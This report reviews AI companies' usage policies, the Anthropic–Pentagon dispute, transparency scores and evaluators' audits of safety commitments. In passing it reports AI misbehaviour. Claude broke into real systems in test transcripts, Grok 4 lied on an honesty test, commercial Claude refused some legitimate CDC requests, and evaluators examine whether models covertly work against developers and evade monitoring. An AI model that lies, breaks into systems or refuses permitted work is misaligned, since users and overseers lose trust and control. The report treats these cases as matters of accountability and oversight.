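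Until October 2022, developers needed OpenAI's approval for each application before launching it, according to the company's changelog. On November 9, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI also dropped its registration requirement and began relying on monitoring instead. It has since brought back prior approval for a few risky cases, such as services that give third parties direct access to its models.

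### What the companies forbid

The policies differ considerably in detail. The table shows the main rules for ordinary customers, using texts from 2024 and 2025 for Google, Meta and xAI. Meta's rules are those for Llama, its family of open-weight models.

| Company | Weapons | Surveillance | Cyber operations | Political persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No designing, making or operating weapons, including software for targeting | No tracking people without their consent, including for policing or battlefield management | No attacks or searches for flaws without the system owner's permission | No deceiving voters or suppressing turnout |
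| OpenAI | No developing, buying or using weapons | No unauthorised monitoring or profiling; no real-time biometric identification in public | No malicious or abusive activity | No political campaigning or lobbying |
| Google | No rule that names weapons, but a ban on aiding illegal acts and violent extremism | No tracking or monitoring people without their consent | No malware, phishing or interference with infrastructure | No deceptive claims about democratic processes |
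| Meta (Llama) | No military use or weapons development | No espionage; no gathering sensitive data without a legal right to it | No malicious code | No disinformation |
| xAI | No biological, chemical or other weapons of mass destruction | No violating people's privacy | A general ban on illegal and harmful acts | No separate rule |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies differ most on politics. OpenAI bans campaigning even when it is truthful, whereas Anthropic bans deception and seems to allow an honest campaign leaflet. OpenAI's rule is simpler to state but hard to enforce, since a speech for a candidate can look just like a student's exercise. Anthropic's rule targets the actual harm, but enforcing it requires judging whether a political claim is misleading.

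OpenAI has relied more heavily on its terms against campaigning and lobbying since April 2025, when version 2 of its Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion as a risk category. The first version had treated persuasion as a severe risk, so it required the company to assess how well a model could change people's beliefs before releasing it. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through those terms, its guidelines for model behaviour and its investigations of misuse.

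Monitoring can detect influence campaigns better than laboratory tests can, because the campaigns work through many accounts over weeks. But most controls now apply after release and to the customer. A ban on campaigning does not address cases where a model sways a user who has broken no rule. OpenAI brought manipulation back as a risk in its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026.

### Who can grant exceptions

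The companies themselves grant exceptions to their usage policies. Anthropic may write different restrictions into a contract with a government customer if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI may exempt partners case by case, and each exemption covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI also relax safeguards for vetted security professionals through their trusted access programmes. Google's policy allows exceptions where the benefit to the public outweighs the harm.

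None of these companies seems to publish a list of its exceptions. Meta announced in November 2024 that US national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, although its standard terms ban military use. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI compares its decisions on individual cases to "case law" that will clarify the rules over time. It promises to share these precedents within the company, subject to legal and security limits, so the public may never read them.

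The public policy therefore does not always show what governments may do. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the version of Anthropic's policy that applied to US military work in January 2026 permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection.

### How the rules have changed

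On January 10, 2024, OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of forbidden uses. Sumability's *OpenAI Drops Ban on Using AI for National Security Purposes* links the change to cybersecurity tools for protecting critical infrastructure. It also wrongly reports that OpenAI dropped its ban on weapons development. The new policy still told users not to develop or use weapons. In its changelog, OpenAI wrote that it had made the policies clearer and added guidance for each service, but it did not mention removing the military ban.

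By October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* required the company's approval for national security and intelligence work. The version that took effect on November 20, 2026 extends this requirement to law enforcement and tightens the rules against using OpenAI's models to train competing ones.

Google's best-known change was to the rules for its own conduct. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google deleted the list on February 4, 2025. It now promises appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, which rules out much less than the list did.

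Anthropic loosened its political rules in 2025. Its *Usage policy update* said the company would allow legitimate political discourse and research, and ban only uses that are deceptive or disruptive or that target voters. The current policy no longer mentions voter targeting, though its privacy rules might cover some of it. Anthropic also now states that it doesn't exclude any industry as a whole, so an arms manufacturer could use Claude for payroll but not to work on its missiles.

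Customers get some warning of these changes. OpenAI announced its latest revision 30 days before it took effect, and ConductAtlas recorded Anthropic's in October, at least 12 days before it took effect. Neither company promises advance notice of changes to its safety framework, although weakening that framework could affect many more people.

### Anthropic's two refusals

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began as a negotiation over exceptions. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

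On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. Hegseth added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk on March 3. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the government normally reserves this label for firms tied to foreign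 adversaries. It also cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war.

### The arguments on each side

The department's main argument is that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights. Hegseth said no vendor would hold a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told officials in December that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If so, the objection is strong, because a commander can't wait for a supplier's approval during an attack. Michael also argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation.

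Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also said that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It said it had never objected to particular military operations, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

In November 2026 Michael gave a simpler reason on CNBC, saying that Anthropic forbids weapons development and battlefield management and that the department's supply chain consists of weapons developers. He described Anthropic's public policy accurately, but the company had offered the department much looser terms.

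Both sides arguably had less at stake in practice than they claimed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits on military use were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts or read the risk scores that monitoring recorded in the military version of Claude. It therefore had no technical means to stop an operation and no direct way to learn that someone had broken its rules. A written promise could still have some effect, since military lawyers would have to consider it and a whistleblower could point to it.

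### Two lawsuits with opposite results

The department designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on March 9. Its supporters in the Washington case included 149 former judges, as well as OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

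| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Decision | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the department, 2–1, September 25, 2026 |
| Main reasons | Retaliation for protected speech; no hearing beforehand; a designation outside the law's terms | "Ample support" for fearing that Anthropic might manipulate Claude; no need to prove bad motives |
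| Effect | Ends this designation, the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic | The department can remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had dropped its claim about secret access to deployed models. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was a loss of trust, which officials blamed partly on Anthropic's criticism in the press. Lin found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage, because on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

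The judges in Washington said instead that the designation depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so the department could reasonably fear that a later version would refuse tasks it needed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she didn't think the law covered a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly.

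The majority's worry has some basis. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But the same reasoning would apply to any company that trains its models to refuse some requests, and all the main developers do this. The department also tests each new Claude model before approving it. These tests should reveal ordinary refusals, but might miss a well-hidden one.

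On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that no company can keep its safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

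The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court doesn't seem to have decided by early December whether to take it.

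### What OpenAI and others accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a public statement, OpenAI named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and high-stakes automated decisions. It argued that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, because other companies relied mainly on usage policies. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater".

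On March 2, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman announced additional clauses. GMT8 Press' *OpenAI Ultraman* (2026) reports that the clauses forbid deliberately tracking US citizens and residents, including with personal data bought from companies.

The first two red lines sound almost the same as Anthropic's, yet the department accepted them. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. OpenAI's limits were presumably compatible with that clause, either because the law already forbids those uses or because the limits leave the government enough room to decide. OpenAI states in its principles that decisions about the use of force and intrusions on privacy belong to accountable democratic governments, which is close to the department's own argument.

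The principles are also looser than the red line on weapons. They don't rule out targeting or require a person to approve each action. A weapon that chooses its own targets could comply if people had authorised its use and set limits on the type of target, the area and the time. Anthropic's restriction would probably have excluded such a weapon.

Google and xAI also won Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each in 2025. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns. Since his January order, companies that want new contracts have presumably had to accept "any lawful use", but the public can't compare the terms because most of the contracts are secret.

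### What companies publish about enforcement

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly describe misuse they have stopped. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including some that ran influence campaigns and scams. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025 it described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude against about 30 targets and let it do most of the hacking. Other companies can learn from such reports what to look for, and the reports suggest that enforcement sometimes works.

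The case reports that companies publish don't show how often enforcement works, because companies choose which cases to describe and can't describe the ones they missed. Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans, appeals it receives and appeals it grants. These figures are useful but hard to interpret without error rates.

The number of accounts a company bans doesn't show how accurately it enforces its policy. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 10,000 of which seriously break the rules. If its detector catches 90% of the offenders and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, the company would ban 9,000 offenders and about 10,000 innocent users, and miss 1,000 offenders. Another service that banned 19,000 of its 200,000 offenders and no innocent users would report about the same total.

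Successful appeals reveal only some of the mistakes, since many people who lose an account open one elsewhere instead of appealing. To estimate the total, a company could have staff review a random sample of conversations and bans, or let an outside auditor set up test accounts that break the rules. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to report the error rates of their automated moderation, so measuring such errors is practical. None of the five companies seems to publish a comparable figure for its AI models, or an estimate of total violations.

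### Why licences on open weights are harder to enforce

A company that publishes a model's weights can't see how people use them and has no account to suspend. It can sue for breach of the licence, but only if it finds out who the user is and a court has jurisdiction over them.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted one of Meta's early Llama models for military use. Meta said this broke its policy, but it could do little about the copy the researchers already had. The case became known because they had published a paper about their work.

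Some developers have largely dropped such rules. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under a standard open-source licence, with a usage policy that requires little more than obeying the law. DeepSeek has published models under a licence with no restrictions on use. Cloud companies that host open models can still enforce their own policies, but customers can avoid those policies by downloading the weights and running the model elsewhere.

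## How far companies have kept their release commitments

Outsiders cannot easily establish whether companies keep their release commitments, because they have no right to see most of the evidence. Researchers have therefore scored companies on what the companies publish, and in 2026 a few evaluators began working from internal documents.

### Scores for the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. It divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. The scoring ignored leaks and press reports.

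The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores, with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each scoring at least 60%. Timing may explain part of the gap between OpenAI and Apple, since OpenAI had had 17 months to act on its promises and Apple only five.

The 16 companies did particularly badly on protecting unreleased model weights, earning an average of 17% of the available points. Eleven of them, including Meta, scored zero.

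A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. For example, a company could have guarded its weights well without disclosing how. A company could also earn a point by describing a security programme that works badly. The scores are most informative on public reporting, the one commitment that a company can break by not publishing a document.

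Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has met them. They also suggest that companies report their progress, for example six months after signing.

### Two broader indices

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about building, releasing and monitoring their flagship models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5.

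Only seven of the 13 developers disclosed the stages of their model's release. For the other six, outsiders couldn't reliably tell in what order groups of users got access, let alone whether the company had followed a plan.

The average fell partly because the researchers had changed many of the indicators, which made the test harder, but some companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. Effort affected the scores too, as companies that wrote their own reports for the index did considerably better than the six, including Anthropic and xAI, for which the researchers had to gather the information. The index shares two authors and much of its method with the White House study, so the two are not fully independent.

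The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, relies more on expert judgement. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to June 3. The grades for the five main companies, with three of the six areas, were:

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | B+ |
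| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | F | D | D- | D |

The index reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. It also advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed the same month, supports that advice.

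The grades measure how responsible the reviewers think a company is, not whether it kept its commitments, so xAI's F is evidence of poor safety practices but doesn't identify a broken promise. For example, the index gives credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised, though companies had not promised to do either. Each reviewer also chose how to weight the evidence, and the individual grades are confidential, so nobody else can recalculate the results.

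### Late, thin and missing system cards

It is much easier to check whether a company published a system card and when. Several releases in 2025 went ahead without one:

| Model or product | Release | First system or model card | Delay | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 days | None known |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 days | The release was experimental |
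| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None | – | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days | None known |

None of these companies had promised to publish by a particular date. The White House and Seoul commitments called for public reports on models, but neither set a deadline. "Late" here means after launch, which is when companies usually publish.

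Google's explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro is weak, because within days of the release it had opened the "experimental" model to free users of its Gemini app. The public had the model before it had the safety information, and calling the model experimental did not change the risk. The first model card was only six pages long. On April 28 Google published a fuller version with results from its tests for dangerous abilities. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

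OpenAI has a better case for releasing GPT-4.1 without a proper safety report, because the White House commitments cover only some models. According to Wang and colleagues, the July 2023 text, which OpenAI signed, covered models more powerful overall than any then on the market, and the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. GPT-4.1 beat OpenAI's earlier models on an important coding test, but OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models, so it could plausibly say that neither version applied. Still, the model was widely used. A month after its release, OpenAI began posting some test results for its models, including GPT-4.1, on a web page.

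xAI launched Grok 4 without publishing any results from tests for dangerous abilities, though an adviser to the company said it had run them. The model card, published later, reported that Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases on MASK, an honesty test. That same month, xAI published its finished safety framework, which set the limit for lying on MASK at less than 50%. Because xAI set it after seeing Grok 4's score, the limit was hardly a test of the model.

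Delays like these would now be harder to defend, because since January 2026 SB 53 has required developers to publish a transparency report no later than the day they deploy a new frontier model. But publishing a card on time doesn't show that a company was careful enough. Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reports that David Robinson, the lead writer of Astra's card, later resigned from OpenAI and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough".

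### GPT-5.3-Codex and the law in California

On February 10, 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not following its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said this was the company's first model to reach a High rating in cybersecurity. The framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment before it uses certain High-rated systems on a large scale internally, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had skipped them.

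OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance". It argued that its framework was ambiguously worded, and that the company had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models that can also act on their own over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability.

OpenAI's reading has some basis in the framework, whose examples of covered internal systems are limited to agents that substantially advance the frontier. But OpenAI had also advertised GPT-5.3-Codex as a model that helped create itself, with staff using early versions to debug its training, which makes it harder to treat internal use as minor. If the text was unclear, OpenAI could have amended it before the release and published its reasons. Instead, it explained its interpretation only when it released the model, which gave outsiders good reason to be suspicious.

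No regulator or court seems to have ruled on the allegation. A future case might depend on which document the law enforces, since OpenAI and Anthropic now use separate documents for their legal duties. According to Zvi, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that its legal document is weaker than its main policy and contains no binding rules on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

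California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over its conduct before the Hugging Face incident. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices but mentions none under SB 53. One possible reason is the remedy Bonta seeks. SB 53 provides for fines, whereas he wants a court to change how OpenAI operates and make it give up profits from the practices at issue, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

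California's lawsuit bears on OpenAI's safety commitments because Bonta alleges that the company's public promises about safety and security were deceptive. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also says the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI responds that it has investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards, and that every major AI company has the same problem. The court has yet to test the allegations.

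### METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Reviewers with access to internal documents can check more than researchers who rely on public ones. In 2026 METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed parts of two Anthropic Risk Reports. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the February report's section on automated research. It published an updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

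In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low in July. The reviewers attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

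This kind of reassurance weakens as models become more capable. If the July models were safe mainly because they couldn't do enough damage, Anthropic will need a different argument once its models can do that much damage.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. To its credit, it did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's feedback. But a successful veto might have left no public trace, so the publication of one critical review doesn't show how Anthropic would treat a more critical one.

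METR got much more access for a second review, on automated research. It studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

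Anthropic's promises to delay a model depend on the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and a rough doubling in the speed of AI progress is one way to cross it. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and thought that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that the threshold seemed to have been crossed, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

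Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced it, though METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. Anthropic had also changed the threshold since its previous report, according to the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026), so comparisons between the two need care.

Both reviews came too late to affect the releases that followed the report. They assessed the models as of July 15 but appeared more than three months later, on October 20 and November 5. By then Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

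### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for months, so they could in principle find problems before a release. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organisations, including Transluce, a lab that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability.

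| Evaluator | Company | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Safety practices and risks | Similar to an employee's |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, focusing on the largest reinforcement learning run | Agreed with OpenAI; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved staff |
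| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", with few details |

Anthropic can't veto reports by its embedded METR team, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, though the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

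Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unflattering, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The terms are stricter for what OpenAI employees tell Apollo's staff, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Zvi. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip but makes it harder for an employee to expose a problem that left no written record.

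All of this falls short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four assessors seem allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that it expects to deepen the assessments, for which no standards exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

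Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism. OpenAI has given the assessors useful access, including to source code and training data according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But it chooses too much of what they see for their reports to count as full audits.

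Outside reviewers also have limited time and staff. Three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than their own. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says of Anthropic's programme that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab."

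Outside scrutiny can help even before the evaluators find anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident there (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

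Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The assessments it lists as done without company involvement cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download.

Even with better access, outsiders couldn't check most company claims, because companies rarely make them precise enough. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when there is no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a test on time, but may not be able to confirm that passing it means the model is safe.

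### Verdicts on the main commitments

The table below leaves out restrictions that the US government imposed, since those weren't company promises. The verdicts follow these rules:

- Kept: public evidence shows that the company did what it promised, by any date it had set.
- Partly kept: the company did only some of what it promised, or did it late.
- Broken: the promise was clear and still in force, and the company acted against it.
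- Changed first: the company removed or loosened the promise before it had to act on it.
- Cannot be told: the wording is too vague, or the evidence isn't public.

A company can let people down even if it changes a commitment before acting against it. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions.

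| Company and date | Commitment | What the company did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | Discuss its GPT-2 release strategy again within six months | Did so in August | Kept |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Evaluate models every three months | Finished three days late, then extended the interval to six months | Partly kept |
| Google, 2025 | Not pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms | Deleted the list of excluded uses | Changed first |
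| xAI, 2025 | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Had a draft by February and a finished framework in August | Partly kept |
| Google, 2025 | Report publicly on significant new models | Published a short card for Gemini 2.5 Pro after 22 days and a fuller one later | Partly kept |
| OpenAI, 2025 | The same | Published no card for GPT-4.1, which may have been exempt | Cannot be told |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Protect ASL-3 models against a defined list of attackers | Shortened the list eight days before activating the protections | Changed first |
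| xAI, 2025 | Report publicly on its models' abilities and limits | Published Grok 4's card after 42 days; the promise had no deadline | Partly kept |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Give "plenty of notice" before removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Gave individual subscribers 15 days | Partly kept |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of certain High-rated systems | Said the rule didn't cover GPT-5.3-Codex | Cannot be told |
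| Anthropic, 2026 | Pause if it can't follow the required safety procedures | Removed the commitment in February | Changed first |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Report on Project Glasswing within 90 days | Reported after 45 days | Kept |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Release Mythos-class models generally only with adequate safeguards | Released Fable 5 with new safeguards, but never published the standard | Cannot be told |
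| OpenAI, 2026 | Make GPT-5.6 generally available "in the coming weeks" | Did so after 13 days | Kept |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate standards | Paused only the Astra work that fell short of new controls, which it never added to the framework | Partly kept |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Let government agencies and safety organisations test Astra | Did so, though some testers had only days | Kept |
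| OpenAI, 2026 | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing Astra | Judged its safeguards sufficient and published only a summary of the internal report | Cannot be told |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Publish test results for major deployments | Published Astra's system card on launch day | Kept |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Give developers six months' notice before retiring generally available models | Gave 92 days for the later versions of GPT-4o and cited no safety exception | Broken |
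| Anthropic, 2026 | Give at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models | Gave 60 to 62 days | Kept |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Give independent evaluators the same access as employees | Signed agreements for narrower access | Partly kept |
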